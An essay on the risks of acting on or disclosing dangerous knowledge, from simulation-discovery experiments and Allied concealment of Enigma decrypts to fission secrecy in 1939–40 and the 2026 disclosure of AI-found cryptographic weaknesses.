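Researchers could count suicides after people were tested for Huntington's disease, and they could warn half of a group of men about finasteride's side effects and compare the two halves. Nobody can study how simulators respond to a discovery in a similar way. Someone would have to make the discovery first, and if the simulators responded by ending the world, nobody inside it would be left to record the result. Researchers couldn't infer the response to a shocking result from any number of boring ones. Physicists who assessed the safety of colliders had better evidence, because cosmic rays had already been causing more energetic collisions for billions of years.

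We see no sign of other civilizations. In *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, Saad (2023) infers that few have been in a position to trigger a shutdown, and that we should therefore raise our estimate of the risk. If there had been many, the world's survival would be stronger evidence that discoveries are safe, since otherwise one of them might already have ended it.

By Greene's reasoning, the newspaper column warning against these experiments did no direct harm, because the same column could have appeared in an unsimulated world. But many more readers learned from it that such experiments exist, including any who might want to run one, a problem that warnings about misuse also have.

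### A tiny chance of losing everything

Without data, we can still work out how the decision depends on the guesses. Let *q* be the chance that an experiment reveals that we are simulated, *K* the value of knowing it, and *L* the loss if the world ends. Let *t* be the chance that the discovery leads the simulators to stop a world they would have kept, and *r* the chance that it leads them to keep a world they would have stopped. If the experiment costs nothing and a boring result is worth nothing, running it is worth

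*q*[*K* − (*t* − *r*)*L*].

The following numbers are invented. Suppose *q* is 1 in 10,000, the knowledge is worth as much as saving 100,000 lives, and the end of the world would kill 8 billion people.

| Chance that discovery ends the world (*t*) | Chance that discovery saves it (*r*) | Expected value of the experiment, in lives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0 | −790 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0 | +2 |
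| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | +10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 | +810 |

In the first row, the experiment has only a 1 in 10 million chance of ending the world, but that risk outweighs the value of everything we might learn from it. Adding an equally small chance of the opposite effect makes the experiment worth running. With these values for *K* and *L*, it is worth running unless *t* exceeds *r* by more than 1 in 80,000.

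The chance that we are simulated affects only *q*, which multiplies the whole expression, so it changes the size of the answer but never its sign. On these assumptions, someone who thinks the simulation hypothesis very unlikely should make the same decision as someone who is nearly sure of it.

Counting future generations would make *L* much larger. With a million times as many lives at stake, a difference of 1 in 80 billion between *t* and *r* would be decisive. But the loss matters only if we are simulated, and a simulated world's long future is doubtful anyway, so ending it early would lose less. Turchin and colleagues expect most of the likelier kinds of simulation to end within hundreds of years or less. Saad similarly concludes that the risk of shutdown weakens the case for efforts to improve the distant future.

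Greene rejects the comparison with Pascal's wager because the stakes are finite and the hypothesis is specific. Researchers already keep patients ignorant in drug trials, which is also some reason to think *t* is larger than *r*. But as with the basilisk and its opposite, nobody can estimate the difference precisely enough. Here the estimate would have to be accurate to within 1 in 80,000, so the calculation can't support Greene's confidence that the experiments would be a mistake.

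The formula also undervalues the experiment, because it gives a boring result no value. Physicists want to know how fine-grained space could be even if it isn't simulated. If a new limit on that were worth as much as saving 1,000 lives, it would outweigh the expected loss of 790 in the first row. The probability that we are simulated would then matter after all, since the experiment would look better to people who thought that probability was low.

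On Greene's account, the danger comes from how the discovery would change history, so physicists who did find convincing evidence that the world is simulated could still reduce the danger by telling nobody. The simulators might know exactly what the physicists had learned, but a secret that changed almost no one's behavior would barely affect the simulators' study of wars or political systems.

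## Acting on broken Enigma messages without revealing the break

From 1940, the Allies read more and more of the messages that German forces enciphered with the Enigma machine. Unlike physicists who found that the world was a simulation, Allied commanders couldn't keep their secret by carrying on as before, because a message about a supply convoy, for example, was useful only if they acted on it. Each time they did, German officers could ask how they had known. If the Germans worked out that the Allies had broken Enigma, they could change their ciphers, so by acting on one message the Allies risked losing all the later ones.

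### The rules for using Ultra

"Ultra" was the Allied code word for intelligence from high-grade enemy ciphers such as Enigma. The rules for using it in Europe from April 1944 appear in *US and UK Policies and Practices in the Dissemination of COMINT*, a once top-secret report from USCIB, the American board that oversaw communications intelligence (COMINT). Commanders had to camouflage any action based on Ultra so that the action alone could not lead the enemy to the source. They could not attack a specific target revealed by Ultra unless they also sent someone to look for it by air or on land. They were not to risk exposing the source for a "momentary tactical advantage".

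Reconnaissance gave the enemy another explanation for an attack based on decrypted messages. Under 1945 rules for lower-grade intercepts, the reconnaissance was supposed to take place early enough for the enemy to think it had prompted the attack. In 1941 Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, worried that a naval signal from Malta about an enemy convoy had endangered the secret. His intelligence chief, Stewart Menzies, replied that an aircraft had sighted the convoy and that the signal was based on that sighting, according to Finest Hour (2011), a journal about Churchill.

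Orders also had to conceal the break, in case the enemy captured or intercepted them. They could not give the exact time or place of an enemy operation, and pilots heard only details that reconnaissance might have supplied. *Security of information derived from Field Intercept Sources* (1943), an Allied Force Headquarters order about simpler battlefield codes, gives the example of an intercepted message saying that an enemy unit will leave a certain hill at dusk. The commander should tell his troops to stay in close contact with the unit and attack if it shows signs of withdrawing. The troops will then be ready at the right time without knowing about the message.

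The same order banned the phrase "reliable source", because staff officers had used it to disguise intercepts so often that the Germans had learned what it meant.

Disguising the source of intelligence also misled people on the Allied side. Until the end of 1943, the British passed off high-grade decrypts as reports from secret agents. A British officer told USCIB that some readers knew the truth and used the reports properly, while others guessed it and sometimes used them carelessly. The rest threw them away as the work of "untrustworthy scoundrels". Later, French troops under American command, who were not allowed to know about Ultra, protested for about six months against American estimates that the German force facing them was a quarter the size of the French army. The French thought it was four times the size of their army.

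Ultra was often safest to use as a guide to which other evidence to believe. Allied radio operators could trace a German air unit to a small area, but not always to one of the several airfields in it. When Ultra identified the airfield, the staff of the US Ninth Air Force presented it as a good guess from the radio bearings. Some attacks needed no special cover because Allied planes were already bombing villages behind the German lines every day. Planners who learned that a German division was assembling in one of them could simply add that village to the next list of targets.

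### An ambush in the Cape Verde Islands

The CIA's *Ultra and the Walker Case* dates the tactical use of Ultra to late 1941, when decrypts became more plentiful and arrived sooner. One early attempt nearly gave the secret away. In September 1941 the British learned from Enigma decrypts that U-boats would meet in a remote bay in the Cape Verde Islands, off West Africa, and sent the submarine HMS *Clyde* to wait for them. *Clyde*'s torpedoes missed, it collided with one of the U-boats in the dark, and all the U-boats escaped.

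Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, was already suspicious when he heard about the ambush on September 28, because convoys had begun to avoid his patrol lines. The Naval War Staff had assured him on September 19 that a break into the cipher "does not come into question". According to the Naval Submarine League, he now told the staff "that either our ciphers have been compromised or treason is involved". The staff completed an inquiry on October 24. Its report began with the evidence that the British might be reading German codes, but the navy kept using Enigma.

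The inquiry could have concluded that Enigma was broken, and the British had taken that risk without sinking a U-boat. In February 1942, the German navy gave its Atlantic U-boats a version of Enigma with a fourth rotor, which kept the British from reading most of their messages until December. Whether or not the ambush contributed to that change, the loss of those messages shows how much the Allies stood to lose if the Germans discovered the break.

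Dönitz grew suspicious again in 1943, when the Allies seemed to suspect that U-boats were in a resupply area where, he noted, nobody had used a radio for several days. Weapons and Warfare reports that his new chief of naval communications, Ludwig Stummel, maintained that repeated investigations had shown Enigma to be unbreakable. By June Dönitz was telling the Japanese ambassador that a new Allied direction-finding system had caused the losses. This was plausible because Allied radar and direction finding had improved. The US Navy encouraged this belief by sending its captains estimates of U-boat positions that supposedly came from radio bearings.

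German officers suspected several times that Enigma had been broken, so USCIB gives the Allied rules too much credit when it concludes that no suspicion of the truth ever reached the enemy. Meyer's *Der Fall WICHER*, a history from the US National Security Agency, describes German evidence from 1939, including decrypts, that Polish codebreakers had been reading Enigma. The Germans could not find out how, changed some procedures and dropped the matter. In 1943 they found more evidence of the Polish success, and a spy in the US Navy Department reported that the Americans were reading U-boat messages. Each time, the Germans found another explanation they preferred. German experts also accepted that the Allies would capture some machines and lists of settings, but they expected the damage to end when the settings changed, so a real leak could look temporary.

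### Did Churchill sacrifice Coventry?

Many people have heard the story that Churchill let German bombers destroy Coventry rather than reveal that the British were reading Enigma. The raid, on the night of November 14, 1940, killed 507 civilians. *Myth* (McIver, 2002) traces the story to books by F. W. Winterbotham, Anthony Cave Brown and William Stevenson. Winterbotham, a former air force officer, started it in 1974 with a book he wrote entirely from memory. According to *Winston Churchill and the Bombing of Coventry*, he claimed that the city's name had appeared in a decrypt at 3 p.m. on the day of the raid and he had immediately telephoned Downing Street.

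Records from the time contradict Winterbotham. The International Churchill Society (2012) says that by November 12 decrypts had revealed a coming raid code-named Moonlight Sonata, but gave no clue to the target. One of Churchill's private secretaries wrote in his diary on the afternoon of the raid that the Air Ministry found its exact destination "difficult to determine". In a recollection on the society's website, he adds that nobody knew the target until the Germans turned their navigation beam on the city. The society and the secretary both had reasons to defend Churchill, but the secretary wrote his diary entry that day, while Winterbotham was recalling the afternoon more than thirty years later.

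One warning did name Coventry, but it came from a prisoner of war, not a decrypt. An Air Ministry note in The National Archives' *“Moonlight Sonata” and Operation “Cold Water” October-November 1940* records that on November 11 the prisoner told his roommate about a colossal raid planned for some time between the 15th and the 20th. He thought the targets would be Coventry and Birmingham. The dates were slightly wrong. The warning makes the supposed dilemma less plausible, because if Churchill had read the name in an Enigma message, the prisoner's remarks would have given him an ideal cover story for defending the city.

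The evidence that secrecy kept people from using decrypts is better for the period before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, when American codebreakers were reading Japanese diplomatic messages. USCIB quotes the congressional committee that investigated the attack, which found that those in charge had valued keeping the break secret above the information it produced. Many officials in Washington therefore never saw the most relevant messages. The committee thought paraphrasing the messages would have protected the source well enough.

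### A game in which using knowledge gives it away

The mathematicians Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler studied this kind of problem in the 1960s. In their repeated games, two players meet many times, but only one knows which game they are playing. Renault (2018), in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, suggests applying the theory to conflicts in which one side may understand the other's communications.

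In their standard example, a fair coin picks table A or table B, and only one player, here called Iris, learns which. Each round, Iris picks a row and her opponent, Omar, picks a column at the same time. Omar owes Iris the amount in that cell of the chosen table. He sees her row after each round, but doesn't find out what he owes until the end.

| Iris's choice | Table A, Omar plays Left | Table A, Omar plays Right | Table B, Omar plays Left | Table B, Omar plays Right |
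|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If they play only once, Iris should use what she knows and play Top in table A and Bottom in table B. Omar can only guess which column to avoid, so half the time she wins 1, for an average of 1/2.

If they play again, Omar knows which table they are using because he has seen Iris's row. From then on he plays Right if it is table A and Left if it is table B, so Iris gets nothing more.

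She could instead ignore the table and choose her row by tossing a coin every round. Whichever column Omar picks, there is one table in which it can cost him anything, and that table is the real one half the time. Iris then picks the right row half the time, so she averages 1/4. Her rows tell Omar nothing, so she can keep this up forever. If she knows which round is the last, she can also save her knowledge for that round. These are her average total winnings:

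| Rounds | Uses her knowledge at once | Never uses it | Uses it only in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 25 | 25.25 |

Even if Iris uses her knowledge only a little in each round, in the long run she can't do better than by never using it. If her choice of row depends on the table even slightly, each row she plays shifts Omar's beliefs, and they can shift only so far before he is nearly certain which table it is. Renault derives a bound which implies that, in this example, no strategy can guarantee her more than 1/4 + 1/√T per round over T rounds, which is 0.26 for 10,000 rounds.

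Aumann and Maschler's theorem covers other tables too. Let *p* be the probability Omar gives to table A, and u(*p*) the most Iris can get per round by ignoring her knowledge. In the example, u(*p*) = *p*(1 − *p*), which is 1/4 when *p* is 1/2. Iris can also give a hint, which raises *p* in some cases and lowers it in others, and then ignore the rest of what she knows. Her payoff is then the average of u at the new values of *p*. The theorem is that her best long-run payoff is the highest average she can reach this way. The curve *p*(1 − *p*) bulges upward, so a hint always lowers her average.

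Hints can pay in other games. Here is another of Aumann and Maschler's examples, again with each table equally likely:

| Table and Iris's choice | Omar plays Left | Omar plays Middle | Omar plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, Top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| A, Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| B, Top | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| B, Bottom | 0 | 4 | 2 |

If Iris reveals the table, Omar plays Middle in A and Left in B, and she gets 0. If she ignores it, he plays Right, and she averages 0. But suppose she chooses one row at the start and keeps to it, picking Top with probability 3/4 in table A and 1/4 in table B. When Omar sees Top, he thinks A is 75 percent likely. Left then gives Iris 3 on average, and Middle and Right each give her 1, so he can't hold her below 1. The same is true if he sees Bottom. Iris therefore does best by partly revealing which table they are playing.

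In these games Omar knows from the start that Iris is informed. That alone doesn't hurt her the way it hurt Colin in Osborne's game, because she can always play as if she knew nothing. The Allies were better off than Iris in this respect, since the Germans did not know their enemy was informed and at first thought it unlikely.

The table also never changes in the standard example. In a version that Renault analyzes, it stays the same from one round to the next with probability *a*. If *a* is 1/2, what Omar learns in one round doesn't help him in the next, so Iris can use her knowledge every time and average 1/2. Her long-run average is 0.4 if *a* is 2/3, and 1/4 if the table never changes. Most of what Ultra revealed went out of date quickly. Once the Allies had sunk a convoy, it didn't matter that the Germans could tell the Allies had known its route. But the Allies had to protect the break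 into Enigma itself, which would still be useful years later.

### Cover stories and poor watchers

A cover story works by making an action nearly as likely without the secret as with it. Suppose a German officer thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the Allies are reading Enigma. He expects them to ambush half of all submarine meetings if they are, and one in 50, by chance, if they aren't. He therefore considers an ambush 25 times as likely if they have broken the cipher.

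Now suppose he is watching supply convoys on a route that Allied aircraft patrol every day. He thinks they would find and attack 40 percent of the convoys without Enigma and 50 percent with it, so an attack is only 1.25 times as likely if they have broken the cipher. The numbers are invented, but they show how his suspicion would grow if every meeting or convoy he watched came under attack:

| Attacks in a row | His suspicion after ambushes in remote places | His suspicion after attacks on a patrolled route |
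|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 86% | 1.6% |
| 10 | Nearly 100% | 9% |
| 20 | Nearly 100% | 47% |

Even a good cover story becomes less convincing with repetition. Convoys that arrived safely made Axis officers less suspicious, so the Allies could use Ultra for longer if they let some through.

German suspicion depended on how much the Germans thought the Allies could find without Enigma. When German officers credited the Allies with remarkable new detection devices, they raised that estimate, so the Allies could attack more often with less risk of revealing the break. But a reconnaissance plane is a poor cover story if planes appear only where there is a convoy. Patrols also have to cover empty sea, which uses up fuel and crews.

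A watcher may also have to take a loss to find out what the other side is doing. *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information and Short-Run Players* (Waizmann, 2022) adds a third column, which we can call Look, to Aumann and Maschler's standard example. Omar sees Iris's row only if he plays Look, and he then loses 2 whatever she does.

If a different opponent plays each round and cares only about that round, none will look, because they never lose more than 1 in the other columns. Iris can then use her knowledge every time and average 1/2. A patient opponent would look occasionally. If Iris always used her knowledge, he would lose 2 by looking once but save 1/2 in every later round, so looking would be worthwhile in any game of more than four rounds. Against him, her long-run average falls back to 1/4.

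A navy could test whether its cipher had been broken by announcing a false meeting in that cipher and waiting to see whether the enemy came. The test would use up time and fuel, and if the enemy did come, the navy would have to replace a great many machines in the middle of a war. An officer responsible only for his own patrol would have little reason to run it. Dönitz had more reason, and he also saw reports from all his boats, so he could notice a pattern that no single captain would.

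### Acting on any belief one has to hide

The same calculations apply to people hiding private knowledge, such as someone who has secretly tested positive for Huntington's disease. If they retire early, their colleagues can think of many ordinary reasons. A brother who knows the family history and sees them retire, rewrite their will and give up plans for children within a year will find it harder to explain all three that way. Whether they can act safely depends on what else could explain the act, how often they do similar things, and how much any one observer sees.

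People hiding what they know are more likely to stay safe if they choose actions they might have taken anyway, as planners did when they added a village to a long list of targets. Someone who has talked for years about retiring at 55 can do so without raising questions. If they need an excuse, a true one is safer than an invented one because it will hold up when people check it. Even a true excuse can mislead the people whose help they need, as the British found when officers threw away decrypts that looked like reports from unreliable spies.

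Iris can use her knowledge freely in the last round because nothing Omar learns then can hurt her. A person who needs to act only once may be equally free if being found out would only stop them from using the knowledge again. The two doctors who refused to sign the false death certificate for Stalin's wife, however, showed what they knew by refusing, and the people threatened by that knowledge could still punish them.

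## Two discoveries their finders tried to hold back: fission in 1939 and weaknesses in cryptography in 2026

Allied commanders could order their officers to keep quiet about Ultra. Scientists who find something dangerous can rarely give such orders, because other laboratories may be close to the same discovery and could publish it. The scientists' discoveries mostly endanger other people, through misuse. But like anyone who knows something harmful, the scientists need a way to act on it, or even check that it is true, without spreading it.

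### Szilard asks for silence

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If an atom that absorbed one neutron released two or more, those neutrons could trigger the same reaction in other atoms, and the energy would multiply. He patented the idea and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, although he did not yet know of an element that would work.

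At the end of 1938, chemists in Berlin found that neutrons could split uranium. Physicists then wanted to know whether each split, or fission, released more neutrons. On February 2, 1939, Leo Szilard wrote from New York to Frédéric Joliot, whose laboratory in Paris was well equipped to find out. He warned that a chain reaction might lead to bombs, raised the possibility of not publishing, and promised to cable if the Americans agreed on a policy.

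Weeks passed without a cable. In March, Szilard and Enrico Fermi, working with separate teams at Columbia University, both detected the neutrons. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* but asked the journal to delay publishing them. Szilard later recalled that Fermi disliked the delay but agreed to go along with the majority. Joliot's team, which had found the neutrons independently, published in *Nature* on March 18.

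At the end of March, the physicist Victor Weisskopf finally cabled Paris with a proposal to withhold further results. Joliot and his colleagues Hans von Halban and Lew Kowarski replied that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, since the American press had already heard about related work in Washington. On April 22 they published an estimate of about 3.5 neutrons per fission. The true figure is nearer 2.5, but either number would allow a chain reaction. The Columbia papers had come out a week earlier, because withholding them no longer seemed useful.

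Two days after the French estimate appeared, the Hamburg chemists Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the German war ministry about a possible new explosive. Two physicists in Göttingen alerted the education ministry, which called a meeting for April 29. British officials also became interested. German scientists could have counted the neutrons themselves within months, so the paper probably only hastened their work.

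Joliot's team had ordinary reasons to publish, including credit for the discovery and a belief in open science. They also doubted that everyone else would stay silent. Such doubt tends to be self-fulfilling, because a team that expects others to publish has little reason to wait, and when it publishes, it confirms the other teams' doubts.

### The graphite measurements

Secrecy worked better in 1940. To keep a chain reaction going in ordinary uranium, physicists needed a material that slowed neutrons down without absorbing many of them. The main candidates were graphite, which is cheap, and heavy water, which is rare. Fermi's group at Columbia measured graphite's neutron absorption and found it encouragingly low. Szilard asked him not to publish the result. Fermi lost his temper but gave way after George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist, took Szilard's side.

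In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe also measured graphite and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons for use in a reactor. The error probably came from impurities in his samples. The German project relied on heavy water instead, most of it from a single plant in Norway, which Allied saboteurs and bombers attacked in 1943. The Germans never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction.

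Withholding Fermi's measurement may have kept the Germans from building a reactor, but there is much less reason to think it kept them from building a bomb. The best argument that the secrecy mattered is that Bothe would have had a strong reason to suspect his samples if Fermi's figure had been published. However, another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, did work out that impurities were the problem, and army officials seem to have preferred heavy water because purifying enough graphite looked expensive. In 1942 the army also decided that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war.

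American journals did not yet have a general system for holding papers back. In June 1940 the *Physical Review* published the discovery of element 93, a step toward plutonium, and British scientists protested. The physicist Gregory Breit then persuaded editors to send sensitive papers to a committee, which could ask authors to wait. The journals recorded when each paper arrived, so an author who waited could still claim priority. Joliot's team had done something similar in October 1939, with France at war. They gave the Academy of Sciences in Paris a sealed account of how to produce a chain reaction, and the Academy opened it after the war.

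In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on fission. He inferred from the silence that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. Soviet spies had already reported such work, so nobody knows how much his letter mattered.

### One publisher is enough

Suppose five teams make the same dangerous discovery, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, which leaves a 41 percent chance that at least one publishes. An act that any one of several people can take alone tends to happen too often, even if they all mean well. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016).

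| Number of finders | Chance that at least one publishes, if each errs 10% of the time | Error rate each would need to keep the total at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 2.1% |
| 10 | 65% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 88% | 0.5% |

The finder who publishes is usually the one who most underestimated the danger, much as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize. The 41 percent figure assumes that the five teams make mistakes independently. If they all rely on the same calculation, a mistake in it will mislead all five, and the chance stays at 10 percent.

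Bostrom and his coauthors propose several remedies. The finders can talk and pool their evidence, as Szilard tried to do. If they can't talk, each can set a higher bar for publishing. Suppose the random error in each finder's estimate of the net benefit of publishing follows a bell curve. To cut the error rate from 10 percent to 2.1 percent, a finder would publish only if the estimated benefit exceeds zero by at least three-quarters of the error's standard deviation. Or the finders can defer to the group, as Fermi did. A majority of the five would wrongly choose to publish less than 1 percent of the time.

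The curse also applies when any one finder can block publication. If publishing would be good and five finders each err 10 percent of the time, they will block it 41 percent of the time. Requiring everyone's consent therefore replaces the risk of publishing something harmful with the risk of withholding something good, while a majority vote protects against both.

The main objection is that deferring to the group can silence a finder who is right. Suppose one of the five is an expert who judges correctly 95 percent of the time, while the others are each right 60 percent of the time. A majority vote would be right 80 percent of the time, so the group would do better to follow the expert. Szilard took the bomb seriously when most of his colleagues did not. He recalled that Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10 percent and called that remote.

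But most people who are about to overrule their colleagues believe they are the expert, and some of them are wrong. The principle also only requires dissenters not to take the irreversible step alone, so they can keep arguing, as Szilard did. It is harder to apply when a dissenter can't argue without revealing the secret, or when the group has bad motives. For example, a whistleblower whose employer is hiding a danger from the public has no reason to accept the employer's decision.

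### What the AI companies found

The 2026 case also began with several finders. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the US government and leading AI companies had been talking privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

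On December 2, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other federal bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The officials said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The same day, the NSA (2026) urged operators of the government's most sensitive systems to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand future quantum computers.

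Three days later, the two companies issued a joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published on its website. Their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly told the government. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or an exact timeline. They were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They had planned to take several years to move their own systems to the new standards, but now promised to finish in the first half of 2027.

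The companies did publish other results. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two improved attacks that affected no system in everyday use. On November 30, Anthropic published research on the mathematics behind some of the new post-quantum methods. Outside cryptographers judged it interesting but no threat to anything in use. The companies say the withheld weaknesses are unrelated to this work and do not affect the new federal standards.

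### What the announcement gave away

Bostrom points out that just showing that something is possible can help others repeat it. An attacker who learned nothing about the method still learned on December 2 that there was something to find. On December 5 the attacker learned that two companies had found weaknesses separately, which suggests a third searcher might succeed too.

An announcement with no technical content can be enough to start a search for such a weakness. Suppose, using invented figures, that an intelligence service thinks a search would cost $100 million, that finding a weakness would be worth $2 billion, and that the chance of success is 1 in 50. The search has an expected value of $40 million, less than it would cost, so the service doesn't attempt it. If the announcement raises the service's estimate of success to 1 in 5, the expected value rises to $400 million and the search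 becomes worth attempting.

By telling the public which standards are safe, the companies and the government spared defenders needless work but also helped attackers narrow their search. Practical advice has the same drawback. The NSA's guidance told operators to find and remove several encryption methods, and *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes how the maintainer of a respected cryptographic library guessed from that list what the companies had found. Whether or not the guess is right, anyone who gives defenders specific instructions has to expect attackers to read them.

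Suddenly replacing encryption can reveal a company's secret knowledge too, just as an ambush in a remote bay did in 1941. The government's general warning reduced this risk, because an observer learns little from seeing one firm hurry when every firm is hurrying. Paoletto (2026), in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, reports that eight large technology companies backed the call for faster migration. Companies also had a true reason to move that they could give openly, since experts had been warning about quantum computers for years.

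Keeping the secret became harder as more people learned it. If 50 people know something and each has a 2 percent chance of letting out a useful hint, the chance of at least one hint is 64 percent. Soghoian describes several prominent people offering advice or rumors after December 2, some of which may have come from inside knowledge. The knowledge also constrained those who had been briefed. As Soghoian understands it, they are sworn to secrecy, and anyone who speaks out risks losing access to information about the most important event in their field. When an outsider guesses wrong in public, they can't correct the mistake.

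### What silence would have cost

Replacing encryption takes years, so defenders need a warning long before an attack is practical. Suppose that without a warning, defenders would finish in six years and attackers would find a usable method in five. A warning would let defenders finish in three years, but it might also encourage attackers to find the method sooner.

| What happens | Defenders finish | Attackers succeed | Years of exposure |
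|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | Year 6 | Year 5 | 1 |
| Warning brings the attack forward by one year | Year 3 | Year 4 | 0 |
| Warning brings it forward by three years | Year 3 | Year 2 | 1 |
| Warning brings it forward by four years | Year 3 | Year 1 | 2 |

In this example, the warning saves defenders three years, so it does net harm only if it saves attackers more than three. This comparison understates the value of an early start, because attackers can record encrypted messages today and read them once they can break the encryption. Anything that must stay secret for decades therefore needs protection long before year 5.

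A vague warning can confuse readers where a detailed one would not. The NSA called the discoveries a significant threat in its own notice, but the statement it had signed with the other agencies found no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. Both can be true if the danger is serious but some way off, though readers had to work that out themselves.

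*OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (Johnson, 2026) describes online fears that banks and much of the internet would be vulnerable within days or weeks. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that the experts consulted saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to move quickly. Soghoian fears that frightened organizations will rush the change without enough testing and knock important systems offline.

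Saying nothing would have delayed the panic, but VandeHei reports that the secret had already been kept for months, and rumors were circulating before the agencies spoke. If the news had leaked without an official account, defenders would have been just as afraid, with no instructions.

### Should the companies stop looking?

The government may have wanted to restrict the research as well as keep it secret. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, relays a *New York Times* report that the NSA asked both companies to halt this research weeks before the public warning. According to the report, the agency wanted only a small team, coordinating closely with it, to do any further work.

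On December 6, Reuters reported that the NSA was considering formal rules, citing two people familiar with the matter (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). The possible rules included security clearances for sensitive work and limits on what commercial users could ask AI to do, according to the Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, adds that the government might see findings first, and that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused their work. VandeHei had found it unclear whether all three had paused, and the companies' joint statement did not mention a pause. On December 8, the NSA disputed the reports and denied that it was slowing AI, according to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*.

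*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026), by the cryptographer and Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser, argues against slowing discovery. Goldwasser accepts that companies should be careful about how they disclose a finding that threatens systems in use, especially while others need time to fix them. But people trust a cipher because it has survived many attempts to break it, so fewer attempts would mean less reason for trust. And no one can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The article discloses that Goldwasser cofounded a company that sells encryption products, but the argument doesn't depend on that interest.

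VandeHei reports that some officials had a different worry, that China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. Goldwasser's argument doesn't fully answer this, because research creates something to steal. Bostrom similarly argues that a country with a large military lead may end up worse off by extending it, because secrets may leak faster as the gap grows and give its rivals weapons they could not have built themselves. In his example, a country already far superior in conventional arms could be making a mistake by rushing to invent a fission bomb.

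So the value of a pause depends largely on how far behind the rivals are, and nobody has published an estimate of that. If they would find the same weaknesses within six months, a pause gives defenders six months at most and may deprive them of the next warning. If the rivals are five years behind and could catch up only by theft, a pause gives defenders time to finish replacing the old methods. The companies, which have a commercial interest in continuing such research, stressed that American laboratories are not the only ones doing it.

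The subject of the research also matters. Further attacks on methods that everyone is already abandoning would tell defenders little that is useful. Testing the replacements is much more useful, because finding a flaw now could prevent a migration to something weak. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green making a similar point. Green thinks there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, provided it doesn't defeat all the new methods too. A general pause would stop this more useful research as well. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) cites industry figures and independent experts who argue that such controls would damage national security.

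### From doing nothing to publishing a cure

Most dangerous findings call for a less drastic response than fission did. Bostrom thinks the best response to an information hazard is often no response, because the benefits of knowledge usually outweigh its risks and ignorance has dangers of its own. People can also tolerate a risk or insure against it. If they need to reduce it, they can put less effort into finding or spreading the information, which is milder than censorship. Sometimes more information is the remedy, as when a partial truth misleads people.

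The attacks that Anthropic published in July threatened no working system, so it was reasonable to take no special precautions with them. Stopping the search is easiest before anyone has found anything. After a discovery, a pause can keep the finders from learning more, but it can't make them forget what they found.

Telling a few trusted people about a discovery lets them prepare a defense, but only if they can use the information. In December 2011 a US advisory board recommended publishing two bird flu studies without the details that would let others repeat them. Officials struggled to find a way to give those details only to researchers who needed them. The board dropped its objection the following March, after seeing revised papers.

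Releasing something in stages lets the finder watch for harm before going further. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a program that wrote fluent text, because it feared people would use it to produce propaganda and spam. It released progressively larger versions over the next nine months and published the full one in November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two recent graduates had already built and released a similar model in August. A staged release therefore works only until someone else releases an equivalent, and it can't give warning of a harm that appears only at the last stage.

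The most satisfying option is to publish a danger and its remedy together. In 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the system that directs computers to the right website. He told the main software makers in secret, and in July they released repairs on the same day. He asked other experts not to guess at the details in public for a month, to give people time to install the repairs. Someone guessed them after 13 days, and a security firm that knew the details then posted them by accident. By then many networks had installed the repairs, which would not have been available if he had published first.

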